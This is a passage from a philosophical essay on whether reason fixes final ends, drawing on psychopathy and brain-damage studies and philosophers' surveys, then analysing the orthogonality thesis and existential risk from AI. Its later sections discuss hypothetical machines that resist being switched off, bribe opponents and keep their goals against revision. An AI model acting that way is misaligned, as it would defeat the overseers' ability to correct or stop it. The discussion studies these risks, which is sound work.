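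Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tested 109 imprisoned offenders with a different version. Participants had to sort the acts into two groups and knew how many belonged in each, so they could not do well by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, although his intelligence and some psychopathic traits did. But knowing the size of each group may have helped psychopaths guess, and a person can sort acts correctly just by knowing what other people think of those acts. A later experiment, described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, asked some American online workers whether they personally found certain actions acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

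Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, used moral dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In some of the 21 dilemmas, a person could save several people by harming one at a distance, for example by switching a runaway trolley onto another track. In others, the person had to harm someone up close, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups approved of the distant harms more often than the close ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

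The study by Cima and colleagues is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas about harming someone for the benefit of others, the psychopaths approved of the harm more often than the comparison groups did, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 per cent. Cima and colleagues also counted men as psychopaths if they scored 26 or more, which is below Hare's threshold, and asked them "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right. Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked French students both questions and found that psychopathic traits made a difference only to what the students said they would do.

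Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like those above, and others asked people to give or rank reasons for a decision, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Marshall and colleagues concluded that psychopaths do not have a pronounced general deficit in moral judgment.

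Their analysis has limits too. Only about one in ten participants came from a prison or psychiatric setting. Most of the rest were students or members of the public who filled in questionnaires, and probably few of them resembled an amoralist. The analysis also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of unusual judgment, although many moral philosophers would defend that choice. The standard tests may also miss what psychopaths find hardest. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to anyone's distress. When they asked participants separately about causing emotional distress, those with more psychopathic traits did judge differently.

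Psychopaths probably understand a good deal about morality, and any deficit is much smaller than their behaviour suggests. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that researchers have read the mixed findings as showing a puzzling split between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. This split suggests, but does not show, that psychopaths are amoralists. Victor Kumar has argued that they make only "proto" moral judgments, which are close enough to ordinary ones to challenge internalism but not to refute it.

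### EVR

Patients who grew up normally make better test cases, because we can be more confident that they once understood morality as well as anyone. The best known is a man researchers call EVR. He was a successful accountant with a family when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain, along with much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead and above the eyes. His intelligence remained well above average, but he went into business with a disreputable partner and lost his savings, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing each restaurant's menu and seating.

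In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of ways out of awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions, plan how to achieve social goals such as making friends, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people on all the tasks. Damasio later reported that EVR produced a long list of good options and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

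The evidence doesn't establish that EVR's reasoning was intact and his ends had changed. He may no longer have cared about his savings or his marriages, or he may have cared but been unable to turn his concern into a decision. Damasio favoured an explanation of the second sort. He thought that feelings normally mark some options as attractive and others as bad before we compare them in detail, and that without these feelings EVR had no way to stop comparing. If he is right, someone can do well on tests of planning and still be bad at practical reasoning, because he can list the means to an end but can't settle on one.

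His moral judgment may not have been entirely normal either. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave the dilemmas that Cima and colleagues later used to six patients with damage to the same area. The patients, like healthy people, approved of distant harms more often than close ones. But they were more willing than comparison groups to harm someone directly to save several others. In one such dilemma, you must decide whether to smother your own crying baby to prevent soldiers from finding and killing everyone hiding with you.

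*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies with similar results. It suggests that the thought of harming someone in person upsets these patients less, since their skin conductance (a measure of arousal that rises when people sweat) increases less than usual. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Those patients were more aroused than healthy people and less willing to harm one person to save others. Emotion therefore seems to affect what people conclude about such cases as well as whether they act on their conclusions, though these findings don't show which group was right.

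### Can someone judge that he ought to act and feel nothing?

Adina Roskies used patients like EVR in 2003 to argue against internalism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who believes that he morally ought to do something is motivated to some extent to do it.
2. These patients have moral beliefs. They learned moral concepts in the normal way before the injury, and still use moral words and reason about moral problems much as other people do.
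3. They are not motivated by these beliefs. They often fail to act on them, and emotionally charged pictures do not produce the change in skin conductance that they produce in most people.
4. So internalism is false.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that tests like Saver and Damasio's measure the wrong kind of judgment. A patient in a laboratory says what someone should do in an imaginary situation. Internalism is about a person's judgment that *he* ought to do something now, in a situation he is actually in. EVR may say correctly that people should repay their debts, but when his own debt falls due, he may never judge that he ought to pay it today. If so, he is not an example of someone who judges that he ought to act but remains unmoved.

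This objection to the evidence is fair, but it doesn't justify assuming that every patient who fails to act also fails to judge. If, on the day, a patient says he ought to pay, can explain why, and shows no other sign of confusion, an internalist can't deny that he believes it just because he does nothing. Roskies would need evidence of a case like this, and laboratory tests do not provide it.

Step 3 is also doubtful. Internalism requires only some motivation, which a stronger desire or a general inability to decide might defeat. Skin conductance measures arousal, but people calmly do things they think they ought to do, such as renewing their car insurance. EVR's history is little evidence about moral motivation in particular, since having trouble choosing a restaurant is not a moral failing.

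Many internalists would retreat to the weaker claim that a moral judgment motivates anyone who is practically rational. Roskies thought that such qualifications made internalism uninteresting, but the weaker claim is the important one for the choice of final ends. It implies that someone unmoved by what he judges he ought to do is making a mistake, as Korsgaard says of the person who leaves her medicine in the cupboard. Evidence from brain damage can't refute this claim, because the patient may be irrational, and it can support the claim only if we have an independent reason to call him irrational.

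### Whether psychopaths are bad at reasoning

Shaun Nichols used psychopaths against a different form of rationalism, the view that the capacity for moral judgment comes from reason. If it did, people who are bad at moral judgment should have some defect in their reasoning. Nichols accepted Blair's finding that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral from conventional rules, although they seem to reason normally about other things. Four-year-olds, who can't reason nearly as well, do draw the distinction. So do the autistic children Blair tested, although they often have trouble working out what other people believe. Nichols concluded that psychopaths lack a normal emotional response to suffering rather than any capacity for reasoning. (He had a separate argument about what ordinary people count as a moral judgment, which depends on a survey.)

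His argument depends on Blair's finding, which Aharoni and colleagues did not reproduce. It also requires psychopaths to be bad at moral judgment, whereas the argument against internalism requires them to be good at it. If psychopaths understand morality as well as anyone, they might be amoralists, but they don't show that someone can reason well and still fail to understand morality.

Rationalists such as Heidi Maibom and Kennett reply that psychopaths do reason badly. Early clinical descriptions mentioned a failure to plan ahead and to learn from punishment. Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) found that people with psychopathy were worse than a comparison group at choosing between objects that brought different levels of reward, and worse still when the objects brought different levels of punishment. Psychopathic offenders in gambling experiments have kept choosing cards that lose money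 over time. Some Kantians take this as a sign that moral and practical competence go together. A man who drops every plan as soon as something more exciting turns up hardly treats anything as an end. If he ignores what he himself will want later, it is not surprising that he ignores what other people want.

However, the link between callousness and poor planning is partly built into the diagnosis. Hare's checklist awards points for impulsiveness and irresponsibility as well as for lack of remorse, so people who score highly will tend to have both. Prison studies also leave out callous people who planned well enough to avoid arrest. A better test would ask whether callousness goes with bad reasoning in people who are not impulsive. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the checklist's four groups of traits relate to moral decisions in contrasting ways. Marshall and colleagues mention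 an unpublished study of 29 violent offenders in which impulsive and antisocial men gave advanced moral reasons less often than others, while callous men gave them more often. The sample is far too small to settle anything, but the result is not what one would expect if callousness were a failure of reasoning.

Even a strong link between callousness and poor planning would not show that reason requires concern for others, because the two might have a common cause. A stroke on the left side of the brain, for example, often damages both speech and the use of the right arm because it affects neighbouring areas, but speaking well does not require a strong right arm. To show that a callous person is irrational, a rationalist has to identify a mistake in his thinking that explains his lack of concern. A swindler who spends ten years patiently building a fraudulent investment scheme, and cares nothing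 for the pensioners he ruins, plans better than most honest people. A Kantian can still say that he is irrational, but she can't support this by pointing out that other callous people plan badly.

### Wanting without liking

EVR's case left it unclear whether he had lost his desires or only the ability to act on them, partly because "desire" may not refer to one simple state. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that "wanting" something and "liking" it depend on partly different systems in the brain. They judge what a rat likes from its face, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. When experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it, but they still licked their lips when someone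 put sugar in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation made rats eat eagerly without any sign that they liked the food more.

Something similar seems to happen in people. Some patients who take dopamine-mimicking drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively, and addicts often report that they crave a drug more as they enjoy it less.

These findings are a problem for accounts on which desire is a single state with several typical effects. On Smith's account, a desire is a disposition to bring something about, so an addict wants his drug and the rat without dopamine does not want sugar. Sinhababu says that a desire also makes us pleased at the thought of getting what we want. He can allow that these effects usually occur together but not always. That leaves open which of them make something a person's end. Suppose the addict craves the drug, no longer enjoys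 it, and has planned for months to give it up. An instrumentalist who tells him to serve his ends hasn't told him what to do until she says whether the craving counts as one. She may reasonably say that his settled plans count and his craving does not, but brain research alone does not establish that.

The findings also bear on whether disliking a sensation is itself a kind of desire, as Sobel suspected and Parfit denied. The rats without dopamine show that an animal can like a taste but make no effort to get it, which makes Parfit's view easier to believe. But nobody has shown that a person could be in agony and not want it to stop. Sobel can also accept everything Berridge and Robinson found by saying that liking and wanting are two kinds of desire.

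## What philosophers and ordinary people say

The clinical evidence does not settle the dispute between Humeans and their opponents, and philosophers remain divided. In autumn 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers to give their views on the main disputes in philosophy, and 1,785 (23 per cent) did. Most of those invited worked in English-speaking countries, and the rest had published in English.

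When asked "Practical reason: Aristotelian, Humean, or Kantian?", 38.7 per cent of respondents in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* accepted or leaned towards the Aristotelian view, 30.6 per cent the Humean view and 18.9 per cent the Kantian view. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, but about half chose only the Aristotelian view or only the Kantian one, so Humeans can't claim that theirs is the standard position.

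Only 888 people answered this question, which the organisers put to a random sixth of the respondents and made optional for the rest. People who volunteer for extra questions may be unusual, but the percentages for the random sixth were within three points of those for everyone who saw the question.

The question came without definitions, which makes it harder to know what people meant by their answers. Michael Smith, for example, could reasonably choose "Humean" because of his theory of motivation, or "Kantian" because he thinks reason requires everyone to have certain desires.

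The answers also correlated with views about ethics. Respondents who favoured the Aristotelian view of practical reason tended to favour virtue ethics (0.50), and those who favoured the Kantian view tended to favour deontology, on which some acts are wrong even if they have the best results (also 0.50). Neither is surprising, since Aristotle and Kant are the models for those theories. It is more surprising that Humeans tended to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their results (0.49). Most consequentialists think that everyone ought to bring about the best results, whether or not they care about them, and nothing in Hume's account of reason supports that. Perhaps many consequentialists chose "Humean" because they think of choice in terms of means and ends. Humeans were also less likely to think that life has an objective meaning (−0.47), as we would expect if many of them doubt that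 any end is worth having regardless of what a person wants.

### Realism, motivation and specialists

The organisers asked all respondents about moral motivation and about moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* gives the survey's figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how we could know about it.

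| Accept or lean towards | All respondents | Metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Motivational internalism | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Motivational externalism | 39.3% | 44.8% |

We cannot infer from the figures for moral realism how many philosophers are realists about reasons, because a moral realist can agree with Philippa Foot that some people have no reason to avoid acting wrongly. A question about well-being is closer to the dispute over ends. Of the 967 people who answered it, 53.2 per cent favoured an objective list theory, on which certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Only 18.6 per cent thought that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Someone who accepts an objective list can tell the bottle-top collector that her life would go better with more friends.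 But to call her irrational for preferring bottle tops, he would also have to hold that it is irrational to prefer what is worse for oneself, which Hume denied.

Opinion about moral motivation has shifted a little. In similar departments compared on the survey's *Moral Motivation* page, support for internalism fell from 34.9 per cent in 2009 to 29.6 per cent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent. But among philosophers who answered in both years, the two views were level with each other each time. The shift therefore seems to have come mainly from different people answering rather than from internalists changing their minds.

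One argument about intelligent machines, discussed in its own section, needs both realism and internalism. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, about a quarter of philosophers would accept both. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower that share. But the connection can't be strong, because the highest correlation the survey's page lists between internalism and an answer to any other question is 0.22.

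It is less clear that people should defer to metaethicists about final ends than to engineers about whether a bridge will fall, because engineers find out when they are wrong and philosophers may never do so. Specialists may also have chosen their subject because of views they already held. In the same survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion who gave a definite answer believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers, most likely because believers are drawn to the subject. The survey's organisers did not claim that majority opinion is a guide to philosophical truth, but their figures do show that philosophers have not reached a consensus for or against instrumentalism.

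### "Rational" and "reasonable"

Philosophers often appeal to what we would ordinarily call irrational, as Piper does with the man who howls at the moon. A survey can establish ordinary usage. Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2020), in *Folk Standards of Sound Judgment*, studied how people use "rational" and "reasonable". They asked people to describe rational and reasonable individuals, and looked at how the two words are used in news reports, soap operas, legal opinions and books. They also ran experiments in North America and Pakistan, where participants included bankers and street merchants.

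Researchers have found that people associate being rational with pursuing one's own preferences, and being reasonable with paying attention to other people and to the circumstances. In one of their tests, the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. People expected a rational player to keep more of the money than a reasonable player would.

This gives instrumentalists some support, since ordinary people seem to use "rational" much as they do. A swindler who patiently ruins pensioners might count as rational in this sense, and a Kantian who calls him irrational would be departing from common usage. But ordinary people can still criticise him as unreasonable, and they evidently think good judgment involves more than getting what one wants. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in his later work. He called people rational for pursuing their ends intelligently,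 and reasonable for being willing to live with others on fair terms.

The study also leaves out the cases that philosophers find most puzzling. Someone who keeps most of the money in a dictator game wants something that nearly everyone wants. People may call him rational and still not say the same of Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Asking about both words may also exaggerate the difference between them, because people who have to contrast two words will look for a contrast. The evidence from books and newspapers avoids this problem, since their writers weren't asked to compare the words.

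### Whether a moral judgment has to motivate

Ordinary usage bears more directly on motivational internalism. Dung points out that internalism is a claim about what must be true of someone before we can say that she has made a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause people to do. If so, it matters whether competent speakers are willing to say that people who aren't moved have made moral judgments.

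Shaun Nichols, who used psychopaths to argue that moral judgment does not come from reason, also asked students about an imaginary psychopath who has hurt and killed people for their money. The man says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When asked whether he really understands that it is wrong, a large majority of the students said that he does. This seems to count against internalists, who have to say that the man is not making a genuine moral judgment.

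Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* (2015) and got quite different results. They also found that people were more willing to say that someone without moral motivation *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it is wrong. That makes sense if "understanding" can just mean knowing which acts other people condemn. An atheist may understand that eating pork is a sin in a certain religion without believing that it is a sin. Björnsson and colleagues concluded that most of their participants probably had some kind of internalist idea of moral belief.

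Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund, however, had found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of moral internalism in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* (2013). These studies are hard to combine because internalism has many versions and small changes in wording affect people's answers. But they are evidence against philosophers on either side who say that competent speakers obviously agree with them.

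If later studies showed that everyone was an internalist about the word "believes", we would have to say that Nichols's murderer doesn't believe that killing is wrong. But he would still know what other people mean by "wrong" and be able to predict what they would condemn, and he still wouldn't care.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

People may connect intelligence with good ends even if they use "rational" only for the pursuit of given preferences. The psychologists Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one study, participants read about a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI extremely high in intelligence, and others read that the rating was very low. Those who read the high rating expected the man or machine to be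 more moral. The difference in rating accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in participants' answers.

This result might only mean that people expect an intelligent machine to know more about everything, including morality. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation in their later studies. To measure competence, they asked participants whether Tom or OmegaAI knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could justify actions. To measure motivation, they asked about concern to avoid harm, motivation to help others, and fairness. They also told participants to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were, which is close to how Bostrom uses the word in his orthogonality thesis.

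In one of these studies, 362 participants rated Tom or OmegaAI twice, first when described as very unintelligent and then after a breakthrough had made the character extremely intelligent. On a seven-point scale, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for both, and ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants thus expected the machine to become more concerned about other people as well as better at achieving its goals, though nobody had told them that those goals had changed.

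In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much greater intelligence would change each trait. People again expected moral motivation to increase, by about 0.9 standard deviations on average for both the man and the machine, which psychologists count as a large effect. They expected competence to increase even more, by 1.25 standard deviations. They also thought that greater intelligence would make the machine both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These views are consistent, since someone might trust a surgeon more than a first-aider and know that the surgeon could do more harm.

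Myers and Everett call the inference from intelligence to morality a "moral illusion", but some of their results allow a more charitable reading of the participants. OmegaAI began with very low intelligence. A machine that can hardly do anything probably can't be concerned about anyone, so a participant might think that greater intelligence makes concern possible without thinking that it makes concern likely. Two of the pilot studies partly address this, because the machine began at about the level of current AI systems and participants still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent. But those studies measured morality with a general question and did not separate motivation from competence. The question about how far the machine is motivated to be "unbiased and impartial" is also ambiguous, since people may expect a more capable machine to be less biased simply because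 it makes fewer mistakes.

Participants may also have been thinking about who builds such machines. If they assumed that a company able to build an extremely intelligent machine would take care to make it safe, their inference was about the company. Myers and Everett reply that participants read only about a breakthrough in intelligence, and that people made a similar inference about Tom, whom nobody designed. This is a good reply, but the two inferences could still have different explanations. Most of the very intelligent people we meet also have ordinary human concerns, so it is sensible to expect Tom to have them.

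Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, whereas participants said what they expected. Someone can consistently expect an intelligent machine to be kind and agree that it might not be. The studies do show that many people infer kindness from intelligence without an argument, even when given an instrumental definition of intelligence.

### If we stopped using the word

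David Chalmers suggests in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) that when people seem to disagree only about a word, they should stop using it and see whether they can still state a disagreement. In some disputes about rational ends, they can't. Parfit calls a man irrational if he sees no reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, while Scanlon, who uses the word more narrowly, would say only that the man is badly mistaken. Without the word "irrational", both would say that he has a strong reason to avoid the agony and doesn't recognise it.

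The disagreement about the swindler also narrows. An instrumentalist who calls him rational and a critic who calls him unreasonable can agree that he plans well, that his attitudes fit together and that he treats other people abominably. They may still disagree about whether he has a reason to stop if stopping would serve nothing he cares about, but they can state that disagreement without the word "rational". So can Smith and Joyce, who disagree about whether everyone who reasoned perfectly would want the same things.

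Parfit suspected that his dispute with Williams was partly verbal even at this point, because he doubted that Williams had the same concept of a reason. We can try to avoid the word "reason" too by going back to Parfit's example of someone who will be in agony and has no desire to avoid it. Suppose a painkiller is within reach. Parfit would say that there is something to be said for taking it, namely that the agony will be terrible. A desire-based theorist who counts only present desires has to say that, for this person, there is nothing to be said for taking it. Asking a thousand people which view is right would show which answer people find more natural. If nine hundred agreed with Parfit, a desire-based theorist could reply that they all want to avoid agony themselves and find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't.

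## The claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a machine of more or less any intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. Most people in Myers and Everett's later studies expected greater intelligence to make a machine care more about others, but Bostrom had already argued that we can't rely on this.

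Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, and claims only that someone with this indifference could still be an excellent planner. A machine might likewise lack some faculty that full rationality requires and still be very good at achieving its goals. Parfit could therefore have accepted the orthogonality thesis and remained a realist about reasons.

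Bostrom's definition doesn't make the thesis trivially true. The definition mentions no goals, but skill at planning might still depend on something that brings certain goals with it. In the same way, we can define a wine taster's skill as the ability to tell wines apart, without mentioning smell, but nobody without a sense of smell could be a good wine taster.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

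The Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis. If beliefs never move anyone without a desire, a machine could learn everything there is to know about what is good and still have no motive to pursue it. But Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, and he describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false:

- Beliefs about what is good might move an agent, but it might also have standing desires strong enough to outweigh them.
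- An agent might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would move it.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still be able to make it pursue any given goal.

Even if motivational internalism is true, a machine's other desires could override its moral motivation. It could be slightly inclined to spare us and much more strongly inclined to turn us into paperclips.

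It is harder to believe that a superb predictor would never acquire the relevant beliefs, since we would expect it to learn nearly everything. Bostrom could answer that predicting people requires knowing what they call wrong, but not agreeing with them.

One may doubt that the alien system, which has no desires, can have a goal at all. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers an informal test that doesn't refer to desires. By this test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

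Bostrom's three suggestions defend the thesis against an objection but are not positive evidence for it. They do show that an opponent must prove both that high intelligence always brings certain beliefs and that these beliefs always override whatever else the agent wants.

### Four claims about a paperclip machine

Someone who says that a superintelligent machine could care only about paperclips may mean any of four things:

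1. Such a machine is logically possible.
2. People could build one.
3. Building one would be as easy as building a machine with any other goal.
4. The methods that developers actually use are likely to produce one.

Bostrom's thesis is the first claim. He adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligence a goal of our choosing, even if we knew how to make the machine intelligent. He rejects the third claim, because he thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one with human values. Which is easier may depend on how people build the machine. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that people can now place a language model inside a larger system and give it an objective in ordinary words. He cites an argument that such agents are easier to align with human wishes than agents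 trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some of its behaviour.

Tarsney's cautious version of the orthogonality thesis is that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning does not *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. He treats the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals as a separate premise, and says it is unclear whether doing so will be hard.

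*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which bears mainly on the fourth claim, calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence completely from values. The paper argues that intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible about animals, but it suggests only that a mind needs *some* values to learn. Intelligence that serves its owner's needs can also harm others, as a tiger's does when it hunts deer. By the same reasoning, a machine that developers rewarded for making paperclips would learn whatever mattered for making paperclips. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether actual training tends to produce goals like that, a question neither Bostrom nor Armstrong tries to answer.

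### Armstrong's case for the thesis

Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long. A goal might also be too complex to use, if writing it down took five planets' worth of material or if the agent needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

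His first piece of evidence is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and rewards. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number that comes from outside the agent, so it could be based on a count of paperclips or a measure of human happiness without changing the rest of the formula.

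No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong takes a further step. He imagines a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, that sets out to design the best possible machine for pursuing G in the real world. The result, he thinks, would be a highly intelligent real-world machine with goal G. Anyone who denies the restricted thesis must say that for some goal G, all of the following are true:

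- No efficient algorithm with goal G could exist in the real world.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to create one.
- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years and vast resources.
- No pattern of rewards and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
- A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm.

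Armstrong says that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the length of the list adds nothing to the argument. The claim about societies is the most useful because we can compare it with history, in which whole societies have pursued conquest and persecution very efficiently.

### Whether Armstrong assumes what a Kantian disputes

A Kantian such as Korsgaard can accept all of this. Her claim is about what reason requires of beings who can step back from their impulses, and people often violate those requirements. AIXI can't step back, because nothing in its formula allows it to evaluate whether the reward is worth having. Korsgaard could treat it like the alien that builds dams, as an effective planner to which the requirements don't apply.

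A bolder Kantian might say that a machine with limited computing power could become highly intelligent only if it could question its ends, and that if it questioned them well, it would give up the bad ones. AIXI can manage without questioning its ends because it considers every possibility. A real machine has to decide what is worth thinking about, and perhaps only a more flexible mind can do that well. If so, the unlimited designer would have to choose between a dull machine that reliably made paperclips and a clever one that might lose interest in them. Armstrong assumes that a machine could be both clever and reliable, which is the point in dispute. But the Kantian hasn't given us much reason to doubt it. The dam-builder decides what to think about by considering what might affect its dams, and it seems to need no other criterion.

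Another of Armstrong's arguments doesn't need a designer with unlimited powers. Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, and attaches it to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine uses the oracle to find the plan that would produce the most paperclips and then follows it, so the pair behaves like a superintelligence with that goal. An opponent has to say that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

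A critic could point out that neither part of the pair is both superintelligent and devoted to paperclips for their own sake. That might matter to a Kantian, but the pair would be just as dangerous to anyone in its way as a single machine with both traits. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that people could build a superintelligence with any goal they liked. He thinks his arguments make this more likely to be true, and that designers should take the thesis mainly as a warning not to count on a machine having good goals because it is intelligent.

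### An attempt to bind machines by proof

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) hopes to show that sufficiently intelligent machines would have to behave morally. He relies on Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. A machine with general intelligence would act for purposes and reason about them, so Gewirth's argument, if it works, applies to it too. Kornai proposes turning the argument into a formally verified proof. He wants ethical principles to bind machines in the same way that mathematics prevents any machine, however intelligent, from squaring the circle with ruler and compass.

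This comparison is misleading, because a machine can't succeed in squaring the circle but may well succeed in violating people's rights, even if we have proved that it is being inconsistent. Kornai recognises the difficulty, and remarks that people live and function in a state of self-contradiction all the time. He also worries that machines might not recognise us as agents, and that a moral machine might decide to do away with all of humanity except one family and start again. In any case, his conclusion depends on someone showing that Gewirth's disputed argument is conclusive.

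### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way writers on AI use the thesis. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

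Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the broad range of human abilities, but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal.

If we use "intelligence" in the general sense throughout, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and a being that greatly surpassed us in almost everything should be able to do the same. If we use the instrumental sense throughout, the first premise becomes doubtful. Chess programs play far better than any human, but they threaten no one because they have no information about the world beyond the board.

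Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program, which would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous. Those who warn about AI suppose it might realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. But they don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to assume that the program would realise the first kind of thing but not the second.

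Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly *consider* these claims about promises and importance, but wouldn't necessarily accept them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false beliefs. Häggström thinks that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" would mean "leads to more wins". Keeping a promise is then no better than breaking it if both lead to the same number of wins, so the machine would be right to reject the claim that keeping it is better.

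Häggström also doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence, since every aspect of intelligence he can think of would serve some goal. One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but she is still serving the goal of winning the war.

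I think Häggström's reply defeats the charge that the argument must equivocate, because an agent could think as broadly as the general does and still assess everything by one standard. Dung points out that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Being able to reconsider a goal isn't such a constraint, since the bottle-top collector can reconsider hers and then go back to collecting. But Häggström's reply depends on his reading of "better". A realist thinks that the machine can ask whether winning at Go is worth anything, and that the answer doesn't depend on what the machine wants. Häggström accepts that his defence would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and act on, though he doubts that there are.

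### Why an agent might keep its goal

Häggström has a further argument, which he shares with Bostrom, that even an agent that reflected on its final goal would usually keep it. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether to start caring about forests instead. It expects these results:

| Choice | Paperclips | Healthy forests |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 100 | 1 |
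| Adopt the forest goal | 5 | 40 |

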